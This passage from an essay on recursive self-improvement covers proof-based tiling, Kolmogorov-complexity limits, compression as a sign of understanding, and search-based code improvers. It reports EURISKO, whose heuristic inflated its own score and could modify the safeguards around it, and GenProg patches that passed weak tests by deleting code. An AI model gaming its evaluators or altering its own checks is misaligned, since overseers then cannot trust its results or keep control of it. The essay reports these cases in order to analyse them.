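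One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. An agent can start with axioms $T_7$ that imply the soundness of $T_6$, which imply the soundness of $T_5$, and so on, but it can then justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about an infinite sequence of axiom sets in which each set proves that the next is sound for a limited class of statements. These include statements that something holds at every moment, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent could justify unlimited rewrites this way, but only with proofs about statements in that class.

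The obstacle seems to weaken the case for the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares regard the machine as essentially the same design with a default policy of continuing to search for proofs, and they expect that its target theorems would be very hard for it to prove. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only the rewrites for which the machine finds a proof. But there may be few such rewrites, especially among those that change the proof searcher.

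The obstacle matters much less for most actual software. A program can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one without trusting any successor's reasoning, and a program that accepts changes after testing them doesn't need a proof of soundness. Tests can't make it certain that thousands of later generations will behave well, but that is mainly a safety concern, and MIRI's researchers studied it as one. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares aim for reliable reasoning about successors far more intelligent than the reasoner. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it builds successors like itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a desirable property usually can't tile in isolation, so researchers have to investigate whether a whole agent design carries over to successors. Abandoning formal proof doesn't remove every difficulty,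 since Fallenstein and Soares report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### A bound on what a program can add to itself

A different argument against RSI comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose a program $p$ uses no outside data or random numbers and prints a new program $q$. Let $p^*$ be the shortest program that prints the text of $p$, so that the length of $p^*$ is $K(p)$. Now consider the instructions "Run $p^*$ to get $p$, run $p$, and print the result." They produce $q$, and their length is $K(p)$ plus a constant $c$ for the fixed wording around $p^*$. The shortest program for $q$ can't be longer than this one, so

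$$K(q) \le K(p) + c.$$

The constant depends on the programming language but not on $p$ or $q$. A program working alone can therefore print something very long, but nothing much more complex than itself in this sense.

Next, suppose that $p_1$ prints $p_2$, which prints $p_3$, and so on. Adding $c$ at every step would let complexity grow in proportion to the number of steps, but a loop gives a much tighter limit: "Start with $p_1$, replace the program by its own output $n - 1$ times, and print the result." Only the number $n$ changes from one case to the next, and writing it in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ digits. So

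$$K(p_n) \lesssim K(p_1) + \log_2 n + c',$$

where $c'$ is another constant and the wavy sign leaves out a few bits that mark where $n$ ends. After a million rounds the program has gained at most about 20 bits. After a trillion it has gained about 40, as much as five characters of text take up.

### Mahoney's model

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, tried to turn this into a theory of RSI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about superhuman AI, Mahoney (2008) argued against RSI partly on the grounds that a machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. He also asked why anyone should think RSI was close if nobody could build even a toy version in which simple agents worked out for themselves how to get smarter. Three months later he announced a draft paper and a toy program of his own, which he called "rather trivial".

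In Mahoney's model, as Yampolskiy presents it, a goal is a function that scores each number a program might output. A program has the goal if its score never falls and keeps rising as it runs longer. Program $Q$ improves on $P$, roughly, if both have the same goal and $Q$ scores higher in the same time. A program $P_1$ is recursively self-improving if, on a special input, it prints an improved program $P_2$, which on the same input prints a further improvement $P_3$, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the complexity of $P_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that recursive self-improvement is possible in theory but would gain very little knowledge in practice.

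A small example casts doubt on that conclusion. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible, and $P_i$ prints $i$ times its running time. On the special input, $P_i$ prints its own code with $i$ increased by one. These programs fit the definition, and $P_n$ differs from $P_1$ only in the number $n$, so the millionth program is only about 20 bits more complex than the first but scores a million times as high. The bound therefore limits how much complexity the chain gains, but not how much better the programs get at their goal.

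The example is also not what anyone means by an intelligence explosion. Denis (2008), a correspondent on the list, objected in *Re: A model of RSI* that programs and data aren't really different, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed, conceding that by his definitions a recursively self-improving program was no different from any program that would do better with more time. He suggested reserving the term RSI for systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start, and accepted that this excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. The logarithmic bound holds for RSI in this sense, but the systems people now worry about learn from huge amounts of outside data.

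Other formal models give more encouraging results. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines a class of RSI systems and shows that computable and efficient ones exist in a restricted version. In its simulations, running time grew with the logarithm of the number of programs to search, so squaring the number of candidates would double the time. The simulations don't show whether real software can be searched this efficiently.

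### Does a smarter program have to be more complex?

The Twitter user @atroyn used Kolmogorov complexity for a more sweeping argument, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world.
2. A program that predicts more of the world, more accurately, must have greater Kolmogorov complexity.
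3. A program can't output a program of greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own.
4. So a program can't output a program more intelligent than itself.

The third step is nearly right, since the bound allows only a small constant more. The argument fails at the second step. According to the reply, an ideal reasoner may have a short description, because a few rules specify how it should learn from what it observes. A bad reasoner makes peculiar mistakes, and describing them all can take any number of extra bits. One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. It predicts better and is likely to be shorter.

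Perhaps @atroyn meant to compare only the shortest programs at each level of predictive success, as some commenters thought. The second step would then be roughly true, since no program shorter than the shortest one at a given level could do better than that level. But the argument would apply only to a program that was already the shortest at its level, and most programs are much longer than that. The first self-improving AI written by people would almost certainly contain redundant code, poor methods and false beliefs, all of which it could replace without becoming more complex.

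In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky disputes a related argument, that a mind must gain complexity from outside to become better at mathematics. The argument relies on the fact that a program that correctly determines whether each program up to a certain size will stop must itself have at least about that much complexity. But more complexity doesn't by itself bring more ability, and Yudkowsky notes that adding random bits would also make a mind more complex. The limit is also very far away. He would be amazed if a machine with 500 internal states could solve this problem even for all machines with 50.

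### Running time and outside data

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take running time into account, though speed is a large part of what people want from a better program. Consider a program that learns Go by playing against itself. The version that has played one game and the version that has played $10^{20}$ games can have the same source code except for the few characters that set the number of games. If the program uses no real randomness, their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same, even though the first plays terribly and the second plays superbly without further training.

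Yudkowsky says that crediting a program with its successors' abilities is like saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". In his example, a short program simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the winner. The winner is hardly more complex than the rules of the competition, however intricate its biology, because the rules determine who wins. Producing the winner still takes an immense amount of computation, and it can do things that the rules alone can't.

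Real systems also take in data. If $p$ reads data $D$ while producing $q$, the instructions for reproducing $q$ have to include the data, and the bound becomes

$$K(q) \le K(p) + K(D) + c.$$

A terabyte of text contains 8 trillion bits. Even compressed to a tenth of that size, it would raise the limit by 800 billion bits, compared with the 40 bits that a closed program gains in a trillion rounds. Mahoney estimated that evolution used $10^7$ bits of genetic information to make brains that can learn about $10^9$ bits. If he is right, about 99% of what an adult has learned must have come from outside the genes.

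Part of the information argument holds up, because thinking can't supply facts that have to be observed. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, you can't work out how it landed, and neither can a more intelligent successor that you design while the coin is still covered. A commenter on the reply to @atroyn mentions a more general result, that only a highly complex program can eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A program can't generate that complexity alone, so the complexity has to come from its makers or from the world.

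Much AI research doesn't need new facts of this kind. The code and the data determine whether a new training method scores better on a fixed set of data, so a program can find out by running the experiment, which takes computing time but no new observations. An AI sealed in a data centre with a large library and enough chips could in principle discover much better ways of training its successors, but it couldn't find out what had happened outside since it was sealed in.

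## Does compressing a program show that one understands it?

Program length puts only a weak limit on self-improvement, but some theorists want to use it to measure understanding. If they are right, we could estimate how close a system is to the starting threshold by measuring how well it compresses software.

The argument begins with the idea that to understand something is to have a short description from which its details follow. Suppose one child has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and another has learned how to multiply. The first child knows 144 separate facts, while the second knows a few rules and can use them to work out all 144, as well as to multiply 13 by 14. The rules are shorter than the table because they capture what the facts have in common, which is also why they work on new cases.

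Very few sequences can be shortened by even ten bits, so a system that saves 100 has almost certainly found a real pattern, not just been lucky. A system that can make a program much shorter without changing its behaviour has therefore presumably worked out what the program does and which parts were redundant. The number of bits saved would measure how much it had understood.

### From Solomonoff to compression progress

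Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a mathematical form in 1964. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, summarizes it with the formula

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|},$$

which gives a probability to every sequence $x$ of observations. The sum covers all the programs $p$ that print $x$ on a computer $U$, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If one program that fits the observations is 10 bits shorter than another, it counts 1,024 times as much. Solomonoff proved that this method eventually predicts any computable sequence correctly, though no program can carry out the full calculation. Franz infers that finding short programs for arbitrary data would solve the whole problem of inference, and that AI research should concentrate on general compression.

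Gregory Chaitin, who independently discovered Kolmogorov complexity, later offered the slogan "comprehension is compression". Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) applied the idea to programs. Baum regarded the mind as a program that evolution had produced, and argued that such a compact program could handle so many situations only by exploiting real structure in the world. His claim is about what a compact program understands, so it doesn't tell us what someone gains in understanding by compressing one.

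In 1999, Matt Mahoney, whose model of RSI gave the logarithmic bound, proposed text compression as a test for AI. Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has rewarded people who compress a file of Wikipedia text further than anyone had before, on the premise that compressing information well amounts to intelligence. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes measuring the intelligence of whole agent systems in bits.

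Schmidhuber has long been more interested in improvements in compression than in the level of compression a system has reached. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) connect this to RSI in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They think one bottleneck for a self-improving system is knowing in advance which data or tasks it could learn from. A system that looked for whatever it predicts worst would get stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable and never teaches it anything. Compression progress is the reduction in the total length of the system's model plus the data encoded with the model's help. Seeking this kind of progress steers the system away from static, because the encoding of static never gets any shorter.

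However, a system can measure this progress only after spending the computing time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, in an abstract setting, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the gap since the last one, so recent progress suggests more will follow. Their experiments confirm the trend on very simple kinds of program. The trend may not carry over to AI research, where a new idea from another field can end a long period without progress.

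### Two ways to compress a program

"Compressing a program" can mean compressing its text or finding a shorter program that does the same thing. A text compressor must restore every character, including comments, bugs and variable names, while the shorter program only has to behave the same way. The argument about understanding mostly concerns finding shorter programs, but much of the evidence from language models concerns compressing text.

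The two measures can easily differ. Replacing a variable's name with 20 random letters doesn't change the program's behavior or the length of the shortest equivalent program, but a text compressor has to store the new name, which takes about 94 bits.

For an example of the second kind of compression, consider this routine in the Python language. It sorts a list by inserting each item into its proper place among the items it has already sorted:

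```
def sort(items):
    done = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(done) and done[i] < x:
            i += 1
        done.insert(i, x)
    return done
```

The routine is about 170 characters long. Eight different items can arrive in 40,320 orders, so we could instead sort them using a table with one entry for each order. Each entry would have eight digits, giving the position of the smallest item, then of the next smallest, and so on. The table would take 322,560 digits, about 1,900 times the length of the routine. A compressor that used only the fact that each entry was some arrangement of eight positions would still need about 77,000 bytes.

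The table is also useless for a list of nine items. A table for nine would take nearly 3.3 million digits, while the routine handles a list of any length unchanged. If a system were given only the table for eight and wrote the routine, it would be hard to deny that it had understood something.

Suppose instead that the items are always the numbers 1 to 8, and the table records the sorted lists themselves. Every entry is then 12345678, so the shortest program that matches the table ignores its input and returns 12345678. It gets all 40,320 orderings right without sorting anything. Similarly, a system that shortens real software and checks the result against a limited set of tests can produce a program that passes them without doing what the original did.

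### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

You can turn any predictor, including a language model, into a compressor. If the predictor gives the next symbol a probability $p$, encoding that symbol takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A symbol with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one with a probability close to 1 takes almost none.

The standard method is arithmetic coding:

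1. Take the numbers between 0 and 1 and divide them into segments, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the predicted probabilities.
2. Keep the segment for the symbol that actually comes first, and divide it in the same way for the second symbol.
3. Continue to the end of the text, then write down a number inside the segment that remains.

The final segment's width is the product of all the probabilities, and writing down a number inside a segment of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits. The cost of the whole text is therefore the sum of the costs of its symbols:

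$$-\log_2 (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i.$$

Anyone with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the text. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a letter makes the compressed text 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of one in eight.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a list of 74 numbers that takes 592 bits to store directly. Part of the list rises in steps of three: 110, 113, 116 and so on. By the time the run reaches 173, a language model gives that number a probability of about 0.25, so encoding it takes 2 bits. The list then jumps to 156, which the model had given a probability of only about 0.0005, so encoding it takes 11 bits. The model compresses the entire list to 416 bits, while a short program that generates the list takes 320. The common file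 compressor gzip makes the list longer.

Developers train language models to reduce this quantity on huge amounts of text, so they are in effect training compressors. The comparison usually leaves out the model's size, even though you need the model to recover the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers this acceptable because the model's size becomes negligible when the model compresses enough text. But the size matters a lot for a single file. A model with 8 billion weights occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the Hutter Prize file is one gigabyte.

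### Models that compress code better are better at coding

Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress better also score higher on benchmarks, using 31 publicly available models and 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For coding, they collected 98 million characters of recent, mostly Python code from GitHub and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress it. They compared that figure with the model's average score on three tests of writing Python.

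Bits per character and average score were closely related across all three areas, with a correlation of −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that the scores fell exactly on a straight line, with fewer bits always going with higher scores. The fitted line typically missed a model's score by about 3 percentage points. Scores on each of the three coding tests had a correlation with bits per character of −0.9 or stronger.

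The relationship depends on which text the models compress. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared compression of code with scores on general knowledge. Even among the coding tests, compression tracked scores most closely on one about data science, probably because much of the GitHub code was about that too. DeepSeek's coding models scored consistently higher than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models had trained on material similar to the tests, but couldn't check.

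A correlation across models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Taller children tend to be better readers because both height and reading improve with age, but stretching a child wouldn't help. Similarly, larger models with more training get better at both compressing code and writing it, and the correlation would appear even if neither ability depended much on the other. (There is a more direct connection here than with height, since a language model writes code by predicting it.)

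In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer coding models and at first found no clear relationship. This was partly because the models often answered in the wrong format or left placeholders instead of finished code. The researchers gave each model a little extra training to fix the format, then tested the models on writing, explaining, predicting and repairing code in several languages. They measured compression on 17 million characters of code from projects created after the models' training data ended.

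With these changes, a strong relationship returned, but it was curved. The logarithm of the score rose steadily as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of −0.956, so each bit saved raised the score by roughly the same proportion. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for this fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the two errors may not be directly comparable because one fit uses scores and the other uses their logarithms.

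The individual tasks fit the curve less well than the average did, and the scatter was especially large for code repair. Xuyang and colleagues attribute this scatter to a repair test with few problems, most of them hard. That may be right, but it leaves the argument with weaker evidence on the task most like improving an existing program. They also accept that the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

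### Asking for the short program itself

The KoLMogorov Test comes closer to the original argument, because it has models write short programs rather than predict text. Yoran and colleagues gave models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest Python program that prints each one. Some sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia or human DNA, usually in pieces of 128 bytes. Other sequences were certain to contain a pattern, because they were produced by randomly generated programs in a small language for repeating, reversing, merging and otherwise manipulating lists.

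OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program for about 45% of the generated sequences and 54% of the Wikipedia ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did so for 33% and 6.5%. Even the correct programs were usually longer than the data compressed with gzip, and GPT-4o's programs for Wikipedia text were nearly twice as long. In a sample of correct programs for the natural data, more than 95% mostly repeated the input, compared with about 20% for the generated sequences.

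Both models date from 2024, so current models may well do much better. Yoran and colleagues also trained their own model on a million pairs of generated programs and sequences. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new generated sequences, and these programs were on average 44% shorter than the gzip versions. But it almost never succeeded on speech, text or DNA. A system can therefore be excellent at finding short programs for one family of data and fail almost completely on others, so success on a compression test may show a narrow skill rather than general understanding.

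*CodeGolf Bench* (2026) tests models on code golf, in which programmers compete to solve a problem in as few characters as possible. It takes 115 problems and 60 programming languages from a code golf website, which runs each program automatically, and it ranks models against the people who submitted solutions. The model has to write a short program that does something specific, but it starts from a description of the task. An improver would start from a long program that already works, and would first have to figure out what that program was for. Yoran and colleagues leave the compression of executable programs to future work.

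### Solving puzzles by compressing them

The best evidence that compression can produce something like understanding comes from a very small system called CompressARC. Liao and Gu (*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, 2025) built it to solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark by François Chollet. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

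CompressARC treats this as code golf. It looks for a short program that prints the entire puzzle, including the missing grid, which the program may fill in with anything. If the program already contains the rule, an exception for the missing grid would lengthen it, so the shortest program should fill in the right answer. Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance and leave space for the weights of a small neural network and its input. They then adjust the weights and input by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, to reduce an estimate of the program's total length.

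The network has only 76,000 weights and starts each puzzle with random values for them, with no training on other data. After about 20 minutes per puzzle, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. A conventional network that also trained only on the puzzle it was solving got 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's ARC competition, repeats the 20% figure and lists the work third among its paper awards.

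Liao and Gu also looked at what the network had stored for a puzzle in which the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. Almost all the information in the compressed puzzle was in 4 of 18 components, which contained the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions. A person would notice more or less the same things. Compression had separated the rule from the irrelevant details without any examples from other puzzles.

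However, much of the understanding came from Liao and Gu. They designed the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours would make no difference, and gave it operations suited to grids. Those operations let it continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one. An earlier solver in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) also looked for the shortest description, with 30 seconds for each task, and solved only 6 of 400 evaluation tasks. Looking for short descriptions therefore isn't enough by itself, and methods that don't explicitly look for them can do much better. Liao and Gu list a score of 87.5%, on a different set of ARC puzzles, for OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet-scale data.

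### Short code isn't always good code

Winning code golf programs are notoriously hard to read and change, which is a reason to doubt brevity as a guide to improvement. For example, suppose a restaurant's billing program adds a 20% sales tax and a 20% service charge. The shortest version defines 20% once and uses it for both, so it doesn't record that these are separate rates that happen to be equal. When the tax goes up and someone changes the number, the service charge goes up too.

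A defender of compression can reply that we should compress the program's whole history instead of one version. If the tax changes over fifty versions and the service charge doesn't, keeping the two numbers separate makes the total description shorter. Similarly, the shortest description of a thousand programs would put the procedures they share into a library, as good programmers do. This reply seems right, but an improver has to decide whether to keep the numbers separate before it has seen the later versions. To decide well, it needs to know something about taxes and restaurants as well as about the code.

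*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Two systems might compress a program to the same number of bits, one after seeing ten similar programs and the other after seeing ten million. Chollet would say the first is far more intelligent, but the compressed size doesn't show this difference.

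This objection is weaker if we count all the bits a system spends while it is still learning. After ten programs, the first system would begin to predict well and save bits on nearly everything that followed, so its total would be much lower. By this measure, a system that learns faster compresses better, so the two views are closer than they first appear. But Huang and colleagues measured models that had finished training, so their results don't reflect how quickly the models learned.

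A compressor can also save a lot of bits without representing what a program does. Source files are full of indentation, licence notices and stock phrases, and a large model may have memorized some files. Both studies of language models tried to rule out memorization by using recent code, but new files contain indentation and stock phrases too. The characters that determine a program's behaviour may account for very few of the bits. For example, changing the second "<" in the sorting routine to ">" makes it sort in the opposite order. A model that gives the two signs equal probability uses 1 bit to encode that character, while one that strongly favours the correct sign uses almost none. Averaged over 170 characters, the difference is only about 0.006 bits per character. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) warns that a compression ratio alone doesn't directly measure understanding, partly because it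 leaves out how faithful and useful the shorter representation is.

Finally, no general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a given output, so we can't tell how close a compressor has come to it. Franz's partial solution is to run every program up to some modest length for a limited time, record what each prints, and note the shortest program found for each output. The compressor then tries to compress those outputs. If an output takes 1,000 bits to store, the shortest program found takes 200, and the compressor finds one that takes 500, the compressor has saved 500 of a possible 800 bits and scores 0.625.

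For real software, the shortest version of a program is unknown, so a system's failure to compress the program is hard to interpret. A shorter version may not exist, or the system may have failed to find one. The system may also lack knowledge that the program doesn't contain, such as the geometry that Franz thinks a system may need to recognize pi from its first few digits.

### From compressing programs to improving them

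Compressing a program shows some understanding of it, because removing redundant code without changing the program's behaviour takes some ability to predict what the code does. Models that compress code well also tend to write it well. But compressing programs well is weak evidence of being able to improve them, mainly because compression keeps behaviour the same. A bad chess program plays just as badly after perfect compression. Improving its play requires knowing what better chess would look like, or at least being able to recognize it.

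Even when the behaviour should stay the same, the better program is often the longer one. The sorting routine above needs about 250 billion comparisons for a million items in random order. Merge sort needs about 20 million, but its code is longer. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which Franz uses in his test, accounts for speed by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. But running 12,500 times faster lowers the total by only about 14 bits, less than two characters of code, so the slow routine would still score better.

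Compressing the weights of a neural network is even weaker evidence of understanding. Engineers routinely store each weight of a language model in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file by three-quarters and changes the model's behaviour only slightly. They do this mostly by rounding, without knowing what any particular weight is for, and they don't learn from it how to make the model more capable.

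Compression is probably more useful to a self-improving program as a way to evaluate changes. If a new training method produces a model that needs fewer bits to encode text it has never seen, the model predicts text better, and the benchmark results suggest that it will usually be better at other things too. This test takes little compute and is hard to cheat if the text is new. However, it works only on models that haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Huang and colleagues restrict their study to such models because a model no longer predicts arbitrary text well after that training. The agents that might rewrite their own code have usually had this training.

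A direct test of the inference would have many models shorten a set of working programs and, separately, improve the same programs. The argument would be much stronger if, among models that were otherwise about equally capable, those better at shortening the programs were also better at improving them. The correlations that Huang and Xuyang found can't show whether this is true, because their models also differ in nearly everything else.

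## Improving programs by search, without understanding them

A program that understands almost nothing about software can still improve a piece of code if it has a good test and enough time. It works roughly as evolution does, by making variants of the code, scoring each one with the test, keeping the best, and repeating the process with variants of those.

Programs that work this way have existed for decades, and they differ mainly in how much knowledge they use to make variants. Some change code almost at random, while the newest use a language model to write every edit. Comparing them gives some idea of how much understanding a program needs to improve code, though people have mostly used them on other software rather than on the search program itself.

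### Random repairs

GenProg, a bug-fixing program from the universities of Virginia and New Mexico, is close to the random end. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It deletes statements, or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same program, and favours variants that pass more of the tests, stopping when one passes them all. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. According to SIGEVO's 2014 announcement of a prize for the work, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair*, the bugs came from eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average.

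These results would suggest that an improver needs hardly any understanding, but most of them were wrong. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to the patches, the changes that GenProg had proposed. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of those tests checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, so a patched program could print nonsense and still pass. Of the other 18 bugs, GenProg had correctly fixed 2. (The benchmark was a little unfair to GenProg, since 36 of the 105 "bugs" were really deliberate changes that developers had made to what the program did.)

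Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of code. For example, if a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, deleting the code that opens such images stops the crash. If no test checks that the image appears, the deletion counts as a repair. Some patches also introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a much simpler program that can only remove code, and it correctly fixed 3 of the bugs.

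A system that worked on itself this way would be well below the starting threshold. A stricter evaluator would reject harmful changes but wouldn't alone produce improvements. When Qi and colleagues corrected the tests and added new ones that caught the bad patches, GenProg found no patches.

### When three edits have to come together

GenProg may have failed because good patches weren't among the edits it could make, or because they were too rare for it to find. Rarity becomes a much bigger problem when an improvement needs several edits at once.

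Suppose a repair needs the right edit in one place, and one in a thousand random edits there is right. The search will take about 1,000 trials on average, or 17 minutes at one second per trial. If the repair needs the right edit in three places, and none of the three helps without the others, the chance of getting them all right in one trial is one in $1{,}000^3$. The search will then take about a billion trials, or 32 years at the same speed.

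In general, if each of $k$ edits has a probability $p$ of being right, finding them together takes about $1/p^k$ trials. There are two ways to bring this number down:

- A better evaluator could give credit for each correct edit separately. The search could then find one edit, keep it, and look for the next, which takes about $k/p$ trials. For the three edits above, that's 3,000 trials, or 50 minutes.
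- A better source of edits could raise $p$. If one edit in ten were right, finding all three together would take only 1,000 trials. The source has become 100 times better, but the search is a million times shorter.

Long searches also need stricter tests. If the evaluator wrongly passes one bad variant in a million, a search of 1,000 trials will probably produce no false successes, but a search that takes a billion trials to find one real improvement will also produce about a thousand false ones.

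GenProg had neither a graded score nor a good source of edits. Most of the bugs came with only one failing test, so a variant that was halfway to a repair scored no better than the original. Qi and colleagues point out that GenProg's evolutionary search can then become purely random. A rival system designed to search at random reportedly found its patches faster.

Putting human knowledge into the search helped a good deal. Prophet, a later system, learned the features of successful patches from a large collection of repairs that people had made, and used them to decide which candidates to try first. It correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs. Prophet also had a richer set of edits to choose from, so the learning probably accounts for only part of the difference. (Long and Martin Rinard, who both worked on the reanalysis of GenProg, also built Prophet.)

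### STOKE and the optimizing compiler

Random edits can work very well when the evaluator is good enough. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken of Stanford presented in 2013, makes random changes to machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An ordinary optimizing compiler improves such code by applying rules that its programmers wrote. STOKE has no such rules and instead replaces an instruction, changes what an instruction operates on, or swaps two instructions, without representing what any of them is for.

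STOKE gives each variant a cost that combines an estimate of its running time with a measure of how wrong its output is. STOKE measures the error by running the variant on test inputs and counting the output bits that differ from the original's. A variant with 3 wrong bits therefore gets a lower error score than one with 20, even though both are useless, so the search can favor partial progress toward a correct program. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the total cost. To let the search pass through bad programs on the way to good ones, it also accepts a change that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed setting. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change that adds 10 to the cost is accepted 37% of the time.

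Passing tests doesn't show that two pieces of code always behave the same way, so STOKE also tries to prove that they do. If the attempt finds an input on which they differ, STOKE adds that input to its tests. GenProg had no such step, mainly because there is no correct original program to compare a repair with.

Starting from code that a compiler had not optimized, STOKE matched or beat the widely used compiler gcc at a high optimization setting, and on some routines it beat code that experts had written by hand. On a multiplication routine from a cryptography library, its version ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's. But it worked only on short stretches of code without loops, because longer programs have far more possible variants and it is much harder to prove that two programs with loops are equivalent. STOKE also couldn't change what the code did, since its evaluator counted any difference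 in behaviour as an error.

### Eurisko's heuristics

Douglas Lenat built much more knowledge into the part of his programs that generated variants. His first system, AM, searched for mathematical concepts using heuristics he had written. Ren and colleagues describe it as a search over symbolic programs that encoded mathematical ideas. Its successor, EURISKO, could also change the heuristics, so it comes closer to recursive self-improvement than GenProg or STOKE.

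EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game between fleets of spaceships. Lenat had it design a fleet for a national tournament in 1981, with simulated battles to score the designs, and the fleet won. The organizers changed the rules the following year, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win because he had done the pruning by hand.

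The program could also interfere with its own scoring. One heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced something valuable. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

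Lenat and John Seely Brown tried to explain the two programs' successes and limits in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They thought AM had done well because its programming language, Lisp, was unusually close to mathematics, so small changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful concept. For example, a Lisp function can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. If you remove the comparison of items, the function tests whether the lists have the same length. This is a step towards the idea of a number, whereas random edits to most programs produce nothing as interesting.

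Heuristics were much longer than mathematical definitions when written in Lisp, and small changes to them usually produced rubbish. Lenat therefore designed a new language for EURISKO that divided each heuristic into many small parts, so that changing one part was more likely to make sense. This raised $p$, in the terms of the example above. It worked for a while, but the gains depended on knowledge he had built in, and the program made fewer valuable discoveries as it used that knowledge up. Lenat concluded that a program needs to know a great deal before it can learn much more, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

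### Asking a language model for edits

A language model has much of the knowledge that Lenat had to supply by hand. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind search program of the same name that gets its edits from Google's Gemini models. A person gives it an evaluator and a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts to change. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program to improve and some others as inspiration, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and sends the prompt to Gemini, which returns an edit. It runs the edited program through the evaluator and stores the result. It keeps a varied collection of good programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

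A fast model supplies most of the edits, and a slower one supplies occasional better ones. The evaluator can test a candidate on easy cases first and drop it if it does badly, which saves computing time for more promising candidates.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models and typically needed millions of proposals to change 10 or 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can change hundreds of lines, partly because its models are better and partly because its prompts contain much more information. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model and kept everything else the same, the search did worse for the same amount of computing. The search also did worse when every edit started from the first program instead of building on earlier successes, so the search method matters as well as the model. These comparisons cover only two mathematical problems,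 and the researchers tried the small model on just one of them.

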